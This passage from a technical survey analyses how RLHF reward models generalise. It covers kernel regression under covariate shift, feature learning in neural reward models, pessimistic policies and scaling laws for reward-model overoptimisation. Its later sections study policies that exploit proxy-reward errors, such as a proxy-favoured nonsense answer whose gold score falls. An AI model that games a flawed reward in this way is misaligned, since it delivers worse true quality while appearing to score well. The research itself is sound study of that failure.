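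The accounts are also less opposed than they look, because a kernel can supply the uncertainty as well as the score. Take the correctness-and-length model again. Before any data, let its two weights be independent with mean zero and variance 1, and treat a comparison as a measurement of the gap between two scores, with noise of variance 1. For a pair whose features differ by $a$, a comparison whose features differ by $d$ reduces the variance of the predicted gap from $\lVert a\rVert^2$ to

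$$\lVert a\rVert^2 - \frac{(a\cdot d)^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + 1}.$$

The annotator's comparison has $d = (1,1)$, and it reduces the variance for that same pair from 2 to 0.67. The trained head wrongly ranked a different pair, the correct short answer against the wrong long one. For that pair, $a = (1,-2)$ and the variance falls only from 5 to 4.67. A developer who computed this variance would know to have that pair labelled next.

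The formula does not include the annotator's choice. In this Gaussian version, flipping the label reverses the sign of every predicted score but does not change any variance. Well-chosen comparisons average out independent mistakes, but if annotators consistently favour long answers, more comparisons of the same kind reduce the reward model's variance while leaving its ranking wrong.

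## Kernel regression tested on a distribution it was not trained on

The variance formula for the correctness-and-length model covers one pair of responses at a time. To judge a whole reward model, a developer needs its average error over everything the policy writes, even though the training comparisons came from an earlier policy. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula for this average in a simpler setting, where a fixed kernel learns from examples with numerical labels. Most earlier theory gave worst-case bounds, which can be far above the actual error. The formula predicts the average error, so experiments can test it.

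In this setting, $P$ training inputs come from a distribution $p$, and each label is the value of a true function $f$ plus noise. Kernel ridge regression picks the function that minimises the squared error on these labels plus a penalty, of strength $\alpha$, on the function's size as measured by the kernel. The test inputs come from another distribution $q$, but the true function stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The assumption of a fixed true function suits a reward model fairly well, since an annotator's opinion of a given response shouldn't depend on which policy wrote it.

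### Patterns relative to a training distribution

The patterns of error described earlier were vectors with one entry for each training input. Canatar and colleagues work with the equivalent for a whole distribution, the eigenfunctions $\phi_i$ that satisfy

$$\int K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\,p(x')\,dx' = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

The square of each eigenfunction averages 1 under $p$, and the product of two different eigenfunctions averages 0. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is now an average over the distribution, so for a large training set the matrix used earlier has an eigenvalue of about $P\lambda_i$.

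The eigenfunctions depend on $p$ as well as the kernel, because $p$ appears inside the integral. In the first example, two similar responses, A and B, each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other. If A and B are equally common in the training data, the eigenfunctions are their shared level and the difference between them, with eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05. If A makes up 90 per cent of the data, the first eigenfunction hardly changes, but the second is concentrated almost entirely on B, and its eigenvalue falls to 0.017. With the same regularisation, the same network then needs nearly three times as many samples to learn how B differs from A.

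### What the samples recover

Write the true function as a sum of eigenfunctions, $f = \sum_i a_i\phi_i$. Averaged over all training sets of size $P$, the fitted function is

$$f^*(x) = \sum_i \frac{P\lambda_i}{P\lambda_i+\kappa}\; a_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

Training recovers the fraction $P\lambda_i/(P\lambda_i+\kappa)$ of pattern $i$. The number of samples, $P$, plays the role that training time played in the exponential decay, and the fraction reaches one half when $P = \kappa/\lambda_i$. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment* (2020), by the same three researchers, had already shown that patterns with large eigenvalues need fewer samples when the training and test distributions match.

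The number $\kappa$ is an effective penalty, which solves

$$\kappa = \alpha + \kappa\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{P\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

$\kappa$ is larger than the penalty $\alpha$ that the developer chose. A pattern whose eigenvalue is far too small to be learned from $P$ samples adds about $\lambda_i$ to $\kappa$, and the larger $\kappa$ is, the less the regression recovers of every other pattern. If the kernel has more patterns than there are samples, $\kappa$ is positive even when $\alpha$ is zero, so a regression without an explicit penalty still shrinks what it learns.

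### What the test distribution does with the remainders

Training leaves an amount $m_i = \kappa a_i/(P\lambda_i+\kappa)$ of each pattern unlearned. None of the quantities so far involves the test distribution. It enters through the overlap matrix,

$$O_{ij} = \int q(x)\,\phi_i(x)\,\phi_j(x)\,dx.$$

A diagonal entry is the average square of one pattern over the test inputs, which gives the weight of that pattern in the test. An off-diagonal entry shows how far two patterns tend to have the same sign there, in which case their remainders add up, or opposite signs, in which case they cancel. If $q = p$, the matrix is the identity. The bias, which is the squared error of the average fitted function, is

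$$B = \sum_{i,j} O_{ij}\,m_i\,m_j.$$

The other part of the error is variance, the scatter between functions fitted to different training sets. For label noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$ it is

$$V = \frac{\gamma'}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon^2 + \sum_i m_i^2\Big), \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{P\lambda_i^2}{(P\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}, \qquad \gamma' = \sum_i O_{ii}\,\frac{P\lambda_i^2}{(P\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}.$$

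Suppose a kernel has just two patterns, with eigenvalues 0.1 and 0.001, and the true function contains 1 unit of the first and 0.1 of the second. There are 100 samples without label noise, and the chosen penalty is 0.99, which gives $\kappa = 1$.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 0.1 | 0.001 | |
| Coefficient in the true function | 1 | 0.1 | |
| Fraction learned | 0.91 | 0.09 | |
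| Remainder | 0.091 | 0.091 | |
| Bias on the training distribution | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.017 |
| Bias if the test weights pattern 2 fourfold | 0.0083 | 0.033 | 0.041 |

The first pattern contributes ten times as much to the true function, but training recovers most of it, so both patterns contribute equally to the remaining error. A test distribution that gives the second pattern four times the weight, without mixing the two, raises the total error from 0.017 to 0.041. Variance adds less than 1 per cent in either case. A held-out sample from the training distribution would show only the 0.017, not that half of it came from a pattern the model had barely begun to learn. As *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) points out, error measured on the training distribution is a biased estimate of error on the test distribution.

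Mixing can affect the bias as much as weighting does. Suppose two patterns each equal 1 or −1 at every input, with all four combinations equally common in training. In one test distribution the patterns have the same sign at 90 per cent of inputs, and in another they have opposite signs at 90 per cent. Both test distributions leave the weight of each pattern unchanged and have a KL divergence of 0.37 from the training distribution. Yet the bias is 0.030 on the first and 0.0033 on the second, which is well below its value on the training distribution.

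Ten times as many samples, with $\kappa$ still at 1, would reduce the bias on the training distribution to 0.0026 and the bias under the fourfold weighting to 0.010. The ratio of the second to the first would rise from 2.5 to 3.9, because nearly all the remaining error would come from the slow pattern. Canatar and colleagues note that if every pattern in the true function has a positive eigenvalue, the fitted function approaches the true one with enough data, so a shift eventually adds almost no error.

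They solve linear regression in full, and the solution shows what happens without that condition. If some input features never vary in the training data, their eigenvalues are zero and their weights can't be learned from any number of samples. If a tenth of the true function's power (the sum of its squared weights) lies on such features, the test error can't fall below 0.1 when the test features have variance 1, or below 0.4 when their standard deviation doubles. For the same reason, the earlier reward model could not learn the trade-off between correctness and length.

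Narrow training data can work better when labels are scarce. In one simulation, the true function depended on 60 features but placed most of its weight on 40 of them. With fewer than 60 samples, training inputs that varied only in those 40 features gave a lower error than inputs that varied in all 60. With more samples the ranking reversed, because the narrower inputs left the error from the other 20 features in place.

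A gap in the range of the training data can greatly increase the number of samples needed to learn a nonlinear function, even if learning remains possible. Canatar and colleagues fitted a periodic function of one variable with a kernel made of a limited number of waves. When the training inputs covered the whole test interval, one sample per wave was enough. When the inputs covered only part of the interval, a good fit outside the training range took about 250 samples per wave, because some of the eigenvalues had fallen almost to zero.

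### The derivation and the digit experiment

Canatar and colleagues derived the formula with the replica method, a technique from the statistical physics of disordered materials. They needed the average of a logarithm over all possible training sets, which is hard to calculate directly. Instead, they averaged the $n$-th power of the quantity inside the logarithm for whole numbers $n$, treated the resulting expression as valid for any $n$, and let $n$ shrink to zero. That extension from whole numbers lacks a general proof, and they say the method is not fully rigorous. They also treat the prediction errors on training inputs as Gaussian, and their result formally holds in the limit of infinitely many samples.

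Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) later gave this kind of result more rigorous support for ridge regression. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, they used random-matrix theory to derive the error under distribution shift without assuming Gaussian features or a linear true function. For neural network kernels, most of the support comes from simulations, in which Canatar and colleagues found the formula accurate even with a few samples.

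The main test used 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s from the MNIST collection, with labels of −1 and 1 and equal training probability for every image. The formula gives the expected error as a smooth function of each image's probability in the test, so the researchers could adjust those probabilities by gradient descent to lower the error, or by gradient ascent to raise it. They compared the predicted errors with those of actual regressions, using the neural tangent kernel of a depth-3 network, and with those of trained networks of that depth with 2,000 units per layer. The three agreed closely over 35 random trials. Compared with testing on all images equally, the error was lower on the distribution found by descent and higher on the one found by ascent. Images with high probability in one tended to have low probability in the other.

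As the optimisation continued, each test distribution concentrated more and more on one image. The most helpful distribution improves accuracy by testing repeatedly on the image where the average fitted function is most accurate. Both distributions only reweight images that the training set could have contained, whereas a policy can write responses unlike any in the comparisons.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to that situation, Canatar and colleagues added noise to the images, collected those that a kernel model misclassified only with the noise, and gave them zero probability in training. These images received considerably more probability when the test distribution was optimised to increase the model's error than when it was optimised to reduce it.

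A reverse experiment kept the test distribution uniform and optimised which images to train on. With 30 training samples, the best distribution favoured images near the centre of their class and beat uniform sampling. But distributions optimised for a small number of samples could do worse than others when more were available. The optimised distribution generally put most of its probability on about as many images as the number of samples it was optimised for. A developer might therefore want clear-cut cases when collecting few comparisons and a broader set when collecting many. However, the calculation requires knowing the test distribution in advance, and in RLHF nobody knows which responses the policy will write until the reward model has trained it.

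### Applying the formula to a reward model

If a reward model behaved like this regression, the size of a policy's shift, which the KL penalty limits, would be a poor predictor of the reward model's error. In the example with two signs, shifts with equal KL divergences gave errors that differed by a factor of nine. The error depends on whether the policy writes more of the responses on which the unlearned patterns are large. Some shifts in that direction seem likely. For instance, as a policy improves at mathematics, fewer of its answers are obviously wrong, so the reward model must more often tell a correct solution from a nearly correct one. If that distinction has a small eigenvalue, the policy's improvement would increase the distinction's weight in the overlap matrix.

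Validation data can also mislead developers about how much to regularise. They usually choose regularisation, including when to stop training, by checking error on held-out comparisons. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) shows that the best penalty depends on the shift, so a penalty tuned on the training distribution may be wrong for the test distribution. Patil and colleagues proved that the best penalty under covariate shift can even be negative. A negative penalty $\alpha$ would offset part of the shrinkage that the unresolved patterns add to $\kappa$.

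No published study appears to have computed the eigenvalues, target coefficients and overlap matrix for a language-model reward model. The closest theoretical work gives bounds instead. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) accounts for the difference between the responses used to train the reward model and those the current policy writes. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a linear reward model and shows that, if the data cover its features well enough, the policy's generalisation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) analyses the tangent kernel of the policy rather than that of the reward model.

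Computing the overlap matrix looks feasible because it requires only the kernel and samples from the two distributions, not human labels. A developer could use it to see which patterns a new policy makes more common. The coefficients of the true reward are harder to estimate. With label noise of variance 1, estimating a coefficient of 0.1 to within 10% takes about 10,000 labels. That is a hundred times the training set in the two-pattern example, and a developer with that many labels would do better to train on them.

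Even with all these quantities, the formula would only approximate RLHF, where the labels are choices instead of numbers. Part of this difference is easy to remove. One can treat each comparison as a single input and the score gap as its output, with a kernel between pairs built from the four kernel values between their responses. The loss remains different. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses the problem as logistic regression on pairs, for which the formula of Canatar and colleagues was not derived. For a score gap $u$ near zero,

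$$-\log\sigma(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{8}(u-2)^2 + \text{constant},$$

so early in training the comparison loss resembles a squared loss with a target gap of 2. The resemblance fades as the gaps grow. At a gap of 4 the loss has about a fourteenth of its curvature at zero, and the simple count of samples $P$ would overstate how much such pairs constrain the fit.

The kernel must also stay fixed during training. Evidence on fine-tuning supports this for some classification tasks but not for reward models with a new head. According to *ActiveDPO* (2025), which applies the theory of very wide networks to choosing preference data, there is no general proof yet that a trained transformer's predictions converge to those of the Gaussian process that its kernel defines. If training changes the features, an overlap matrix computed at the start would describe patterns that the finished reward model no longer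 has.

The last assumption is that a model's accidental errors have no influence on where it is tested, because the formula fixes the test distribution before averaging over training sets. RLHF moves the policy towards responses that one particular reward model scores highly, so that model's errors do influence where it is tested. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a solvable regression model where a judge selects among sampled outputs. They found that with a badly misspecified reward, drawing more samples beyond some number can increase the error.

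## A neural reward model whose policy sets the test distribution

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reward model whose errors affect its own test distribution, because the learned reward determines the policy. The network also learns its features instead of using a fixed kernel.

An input $x$ stands for a prompt with its response and consists of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. This Gaussian is also the reference policy. The true reward depends on a single direction, an unknown unit vector $\theta^*$:

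$$r^*(x) = \sigma^*(u), \qquad u = \langle\theta^*, x\rangle, \qquad y = r^*(x) + \zeta.$$

The number $u$ is the hidden coordinate, and $\sigma^*$ is a polynomial that has an upper limit. Each label $y$ is a number with added noise $\zeta$, spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Statisticians call this a single-index model. The reward model is a two-layer network,

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\sigma\big(\langle w_j, x\rangle + b_j\big),$$

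in which each of the $N$ neurons has a direction $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and an output coefficient $a_j$. The deployed policy is proportional to $e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Higuchi and colleagues call $\beta$ the temperature.

### Low prediction error, low policy value

The earlier example of a rare, overrated flaw showed how such responses can come to dominate the policy's output. Replacing the polynomial with a simple step function shows the effect on the true reward. The true reward is now 1 if the hidden coordinate lies between 1.28 and 3.72, and 0 otherwise, so 10 per cent of reference inputs have a reward of 1. A reward model that is right everywhere except above 3.72, where it gives 1.5 instead of 0, has a mean squared error of only 0.0002, because inputs above 3.72 make up just 0.01 per cent of the reference distribution.

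| Temperature $\beta$ | Average true reward, policy from the true reward | Average true reward, policy from the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.2 helps both policies about equally. At 0.05, the policy based on the learned reward earns less than the reference policy, which averages 0.10, although the reward model hasn't changed.

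An exact identity from Higuchi and colleagues shows which errors do the damage. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy for the reward $r^* + t(\hat r - r^*)$, which changes from the true reward to the learned one as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The true reward lost by using the learned reward is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 \mathrm{Cov}_{x\sim\pi_t}\big(r^*(x),\; \hat r(x) - r^*(x)\big)\,dt.$$

A constant error does not change the reward obtained. Overrating poor responses makes the covariance negative and lowers the reward, while overstating how much better the best responses are can raise it. Mean squared error under the reference policy does not reflect the sign of this covariance, and it averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's.

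### How reward weighting reveals the hidden direction

Training has two stages. In the first, the neurons' directions must align with $\theta^*$. They start at random, so a typical neuron's overlap with $\theta^*$ (the inner product of the two unit vectors) is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 when $d = 10{,}000$. The shape of the reward determines how quickly gradient descent can amplify this overlap.

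One example is the reward $\sigma^*(u) = -u^4 + 6u^2 - 3$, which has two equal peaks of height 6 at $u = \pm\sqrt3$. It is uncorrelated with $u$ because it is the same at $u$ and $-u$. It is also uncorrelated with $u^2 - 1$, because moderately large values of $|u|$ give high rewards, a few very large values give extremely low ones, and the contributions cancel. The functions $u$, $u^2-1$, $u^3-3u$ and $u^4-6u^2+3$ are the first four non-constant Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when $u$ is standard Gaussian. The information exponent is the lowest degree at which a Hermite polynomial correlates with the label, which is 4 for this reward.

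When the information exponent is $k$, the initial pull on a neuron with overlap $m$ is proportional to $m^{k-1}$. At an overlap of 0.01, the pull is 10,000 times weaker for $k = 4$ than for $k = 2$. Online gradient descent, which uses each sample once, needs about $d^{k-1}$ samples for $k \ge 2$, or on the order of $10^{12}$ when $k = 4$ and $d = 10{,}000$.

Squaring the labels removes the cancellation, because extremely low rewards become large positive numbers. The average of $(\sigma^*)^2(u^2-1)$ is 192 instead of 0, so the squared label has an information exponent of 2. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent of any function of the label. Here it is 2, because no function of the label distinguishes $u$ from $-u$. In a more extreme case from the same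 paper, the label is $u$ multiplied by independent Gaussian noise. The average label is zero for every input, so the information exponent is infinite, but the squared label averages $u^2$, which gives a generative exponent of 2.

Higuchi and colleagues show that exponential reward weighting provides such a transformation. If each sample has the weight $e^{y/\beta_1}$, where $\beta_1$ is the temperature of the first stage, then the label enters the gradient as

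$$y\,e^{y/\beta_1} = y + \frac{y^2}{\beta_1} + \frac{y^3}{2\beta_1^2} + \cdots,$$

which includes its square. In the example, the signal is about $192/\beta_1$ when $\beta_1$ is large. It disappears at infinite temperature, where all samples count equally.

Their recovery theorem says that, for any fixed $\beta_1$ above some threshold, a constant fraction of the neurons find the hidden direction with high probability. Write $p$ for the generative exponent and $I$ for the lowest power of the reward that has it as its information exponent ($p = I = 2$ in the example). Up to logarithmic factors, the neurons reach a substantial overlap after

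$$T_{\mathrm{weak}} \sim \beta_1^{2(I-1)}\, d^{\max(p-1,\,1)}$$

samples and an overlap of $1-\varepsilon$ after a further $\beta_1^{2(I-1)}\, d/\varepsilon^2$. Doubling $\beta_1$ in the example quadruples both times.

The threshold for $\beta_1$ doesn't grow with the dimension. An earlier analysis by Nishikawa and colleagues required a temperature that rose with powers of $\log d$, which would make the weights nearly uniform in high dimensions and weaken the signal they are meant to create. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that a temperature below the threshold could concentrate training on a few misleading high-reward samples. This is plausible, but the theorem proves only that temperatures above the threshold suffice.

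The theorem's recovery time depends on its restriction to polynomial rewards. If a polynomial is bounded above, extremely low labels occur only when $|u|$ is large, so some function of the label always correlates with $u^2-1$. The generative exponent is therefore 1 or 2, and the recovery time is proportional to $d$ for every reward that the theorem covers. Damian and colleagues construct smooth, bounded functions with arbitrarily large generative exponents. For an exponent $k > 2$, they show that a broad class of efficient algorithms needs at least about $d^{k/2}$ samples, a limit that reward weighting cannot avoid.

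### Where the final policy loses reward

The second stage freezes the directions, gives the neurons random biases and fits only the output coefficients. It uses $T_2$ new samples and weighted ridge regression:

$$\min_a\; \frac{1}{T_2}\sum_{i=1}^{T_2} W_i\,\big(y_i - \hat r(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert a\rVert^2.$$

The weights $W_i$ make errors count more on inputs that the final policy is likely to produce. That policy uses a second temperature, $\beta_2$, usually lower than $\beta_1$. Higuchi and colleagues compare this policy's average true reward with that of a policy built from the true reward at a target temperature $\beta^*$. They don't compare it with the single best response, because open-ended writing rarely has one good answer. The gap between the two policies has three parts.

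The first part comes from the difference between $\beta_2$ and $\beta^*$, and would remain even with a perfect reward model. At low temperatures, the average reward is about $\beta/(2p)$ below the maximum if the reward drops off like the $2p$-th power of the distance from its flattest global maximum. For an ordinary quadratic peak this is $\beta/2$, so deploying at a temperature of 0.3 when the target is 0.1 lowers the average reward by about 0.1.

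The second part comes from a cutoff. Some output coefficients can be negative, so the learned polynomial may rise without limit far from the origin. Its exponential can then outgrow the Gaussian, and the policy's probabilities no longer add up to a finite number. Higuchi and colleagues therefore exclude inputs beyond a radius $R$, measured only in the directions that the rewards depend on. The reward lost to this restriction is at most proportional to $\beta_2$. But the cutoff also removes remote inputs that a flawed reward model might badly overrate. A cutoff at 3 would have eliminated the problem in the step example.

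The third part is the cost of errors in the learned reward. Applying standard inequalities to the covariance identity gives

$$|\text{learning loss}| \le \frac{2M D}{\beta_2}\;\min_c\,\big\lVert \hat r - r^* - c\big\rVert.$$

Here $M$ is the largest absolute true reward inside the cutoff. The norm is the root-mean-square error under the weighted training distribution, after removing the best constant $c$. The coverage factor $D$ measures how much more probability the policies $\pi_t$ put on some inputs than the weighted training distribution does. $D$ is large when the policies generate many responses that had little weight in the regression.

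For a quadratic peak and weights $e^{y/\beta_2}$ computed from the labels, the bound becomes, up to constants,

$$M D\left[\beta_2^{-7/4}\Big(\frac1N + \varepsilon\Big) + \beta_2^{-11/8}\,(T_2\delta)^{-1/4}\right]$$

with probability at least $1-4\delta$. The first term reflects the limited number of neurons and their imperfect alignment with $\theta^*$, and the second reflects the limited number of samples. The sample term shrinks slowly, since halving it takes sixteen times as many samples. Its hidden constant may also depend on $N$, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a wider network is better for a fixed dataset.

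### The range of safe temperatures

Lowering $\beta_2$ towards the target reduces the temperature mismatch but increases the bound on the learning loss. Higuchi and colleagues call a temperature admissible if that bound is no greater than a chosen tolerance. One deploys at the target temperature if it is admissible, and otherwise at the admissible temperature with the smallest combined loss from mismatch and cutoff. More samples, more neurons or better-aligned features make lower temperatures admissible if coverage stays the same. With label weights and a quadratic peak, using ten times as many samples reduces the sample term's lower limit on the temperature by about a third.

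These are upper bounds, so their growth at low temperatures doesn't prove that a given policy gets worse. Suppose the reward has a single quadratic peak, and the network fits it perfectly except for a slight misalignment of the learned direction. Lowering the temperature then reduces the loss to a small positive minimum and never raises it again. The steep fall in the step example happened because the inputs with the highest learned score had no true reward.

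Weighting by labels is mainly a theoretical benchmark. In a more practical scheme, an earlier reward model, the surrogate, supplies the weights $e^{r_0(x)/\beta_2}$. The bound then contains a further factor, $C(\beta_2)$, which measures how narrowly these weights can concentrate around the surrogate's highest score. In the worst case it grows as $\beta_2^{-s}$, where $s$ is the number of independent directions among $\theta^*$ and the neurons' directions. If the surrogate has a simple quadratic peak inside the cutoff, the exponent is only $s/2$. The exponents imply how many more samples one needs to keep the sample term constant when the temperature halves, if $D$ doesn't change:

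| Weights | Increase in samples |
|---|---|
| Labels, quadratic peak in the true reward | 45-fold |
| Surrogate, one direction, quadratic peak | 23-fold |
| Surrogate, ten directions, quadratic peak | 512-fold |
| Surrogate, ten directions, worst case | 16,384-fold |

The surrogate's disadvantage thus comes from the number of directions in which it varies. When it varies in only one direction, its bound grows more slowly than the bound for label weights, because label weights also concentrate on samples with positive noise. But the recovery theorem guarantees success for only a fraction of the neurons. The others may point in irrelevant directions, and the surrogate then varies along those too.

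A bad surrogate can do more harm through the coverage factor $D$. If it scores the best responses too low by 1 relative to the rest, it reduces their relative weight by a factor of $e^{1/\beta_2}$, which is 148 at a temperature of 0.2 and 22,026 at 0.1. The bound includes this exponential growth in $D$, separately from the powers of $\beta_2$. Since $D$ depends on the fitted reward, nobody can compute it in advance, and Higuchi and colleagues assume that it stays below a known limit. Their rates are useful only when that assumption holds, and it may well fail under overoptimisation.

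### From Gaussian inputs to human comparisons

Higuchi and colleagues report no simulations, so we don't yet know how tight their bounds are, even within their model. The model also differs from RLHF in several of its assumptions.

One assumption is that the noise has the same distribution for every label. Weighting by $e^{y/\beta_2}$ favours samples whose labels came out too high, so the regression learns the true reward plus an offset of $\tau\coth(\tau/\beta_2) - \beta_2$. If the offset is the same for every response, it has no effect on the policy. But people disagree about some responses more than others. At a temperature of 0.2, responses with $\tau = 0.5$ would have an offset of 0.31, and responses with $\tau = 0.1$ an offset of only 0.02. The policy would then multiply the odds of a contested response over an equally good uncontested one by about 4.

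Human feedback usually consists of choices, and any function of a two-valued label is a shifted and rescaled copy of that label, so weighting by the label can't lower the exponent. Weighting may be unnecessary, though, because the probability of a choice is a logistic function of the reward gap. The logistic curve flattens extremely low rewards, which would probably remove the cancellation in the polynomial example.

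Gaussian inputs and random initial directions make $\theta^*$ hard to find in a way that may not apply to language models. A reward model that starts from a pretrained network may already represent the relevant features, so its initial overlap may be much larger than $1/\sqrt d$. However, *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that high noise can make efficient algorithms need many more samples than are needed in principle, even for rewards that look easy by the exponents above. A gap arises for the same structural reason when a network must learn several features separately, and people's preferences surely depend on more than one direction.

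The analysis also assumes that policy optimisation reaches exactly the policy given by the exponential formula. Real runs stop short of that policy, which might avoid some of the loss at low temperatures.

### When the features are already known

Earlier theory mostly skipped the search for features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a linear reward $\theta\cdot\phi(x)$, where the features $\phi$ are known and fixed, for example the last hidden layer of a pretrained model. In return, they can analyse actual Bradley-Terry comparisons and don't need Gaussian inputs. If $n$ comparisons have feature differences $\Delta_i$ and there are $k$ features, the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies, with high probability,

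$$\lVert\hat\theta - \theta\rVert_\Sigma \lesssim \sqrt{k/n}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i \Delta_i\Delta_i^\top.$$

The norm measures error only in directions in which the compared responses differed, so the error can converge to zero in this norm while the policy derived from the estimate remains poor.

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Annotators compare A with B thousands of times but C with B only once. They choose C with probability 0.27, and if they do, maximum likelihood gives C the highest score it can. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response then picks C instead of A and loses 2. The expected loss is therefore 0.54, and more comparisons between A and B won't reduce it. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a problem with four possible responses, where the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons $n > 1$. In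 their simulation, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size, the reward estimate improved under the norm with more comparisons, but the policy did not.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest plausible lower bound on its reward. A response that annotators compared only once has a very uncertain score, so its lower bound is poor. In the simulation, the loss of the pessimistic policy shrank towards zero. In general the loss is at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$ times a coverage coefficient,

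$$\Big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(x^*)] - v\big)\Big\rVert,$$

where $x^*$ is the best response to each prompt, $\lambda$ is a small regularisation constant and $v$ is a baseline, such as the most common feature vector in the data. In the correctness-and-length example, all comparisons had the difference (1, 1). With the wrong short answer as the baseline and $\lambda = 0.01$, the coefficient is 1 if the best response is correct and of medium length, and 7 if it is correct and short. In the second case it grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks.

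This condition is weaker than the one Higuchi and colleagues need. A pessimistic policy requires good data only about the best responses, whereas their factor $D$ also involves every policy on the path to the learned one, including policies that favour overrated responses.

The linear model's guarantee assumes that its features can represent the reward. To represent the earlier polynomial reward in an unknown direction, the model needs a feature for every product of four input coordinates. With $d = 100$ there are 4.4 million of these features, and the $\sqrt{k/n}$ bound is uninformative until the number of comparisons exceeds this number. The two-layer network finds the direction in a number of samples proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors, and then only has to fit its output coefficients.

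Combining feature learning with pessimism would require a confidence bound that remains valid while the features change. Zhu and colleagues call this an open problem and note that their algorithm may not run directly on a neural network. They see the KL penalty as a practical substitute because it keeps the policy close to responses the data cover.

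## Optimising a language model against a learned reward

The theory so far doesn't predict how far a policy can move from the reference model before its true quality falls. Measuring this with human judges is expensive because they would have to judge new responses at many points in every training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model and defined its score as the true reward. They could then measure the true reward of any response while they optimised a policy against smaller reward models trained on the large model's choices.

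### A reward model in place of the annotators

The "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They learned from up to 90,000 pairs of responses, each labelled by which response the gold model scored higher.

Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using both PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This does not change the policy's weights, but the distribution of selected responses has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the original distribution. The divergence is 1.4 for $n = 10$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

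Averaged over many test questions, the gold score rose smoothly to a peak and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the proxy score kept rising. Single questions were more erratic. One was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, the answer with the highest score from a small proxy was "A sponge". Among a hundred, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado. The proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score had fallen from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the gold score was back up at 0.55.

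With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Gold scores are measured in units of their standard deviation, with the initial policy at zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early rise and $\beta$ the later decline, and each method has its own values for both. This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying them on their data rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small shifts.

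### Where the curve peaks

Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning, values chosen for illustration. At the peak the slope is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48.$$

The KL divergence at the peak is therefore about 20, and the gold score there is $\beta d^* = 1.79$.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
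|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping at a quarter of the best KL gives 85 per cent of the maximum gain, and overshooting to a KL of 50 gives about the same. Whatever the coefficients, the curve returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at four times that KL.

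With a larger proxy, the peak occurs at a higher KL. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the same $\alpha$ worked for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.36 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 35 and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.13. Small changes in $\beta$ therefore make a large difference to how far a developer can safely optimise.

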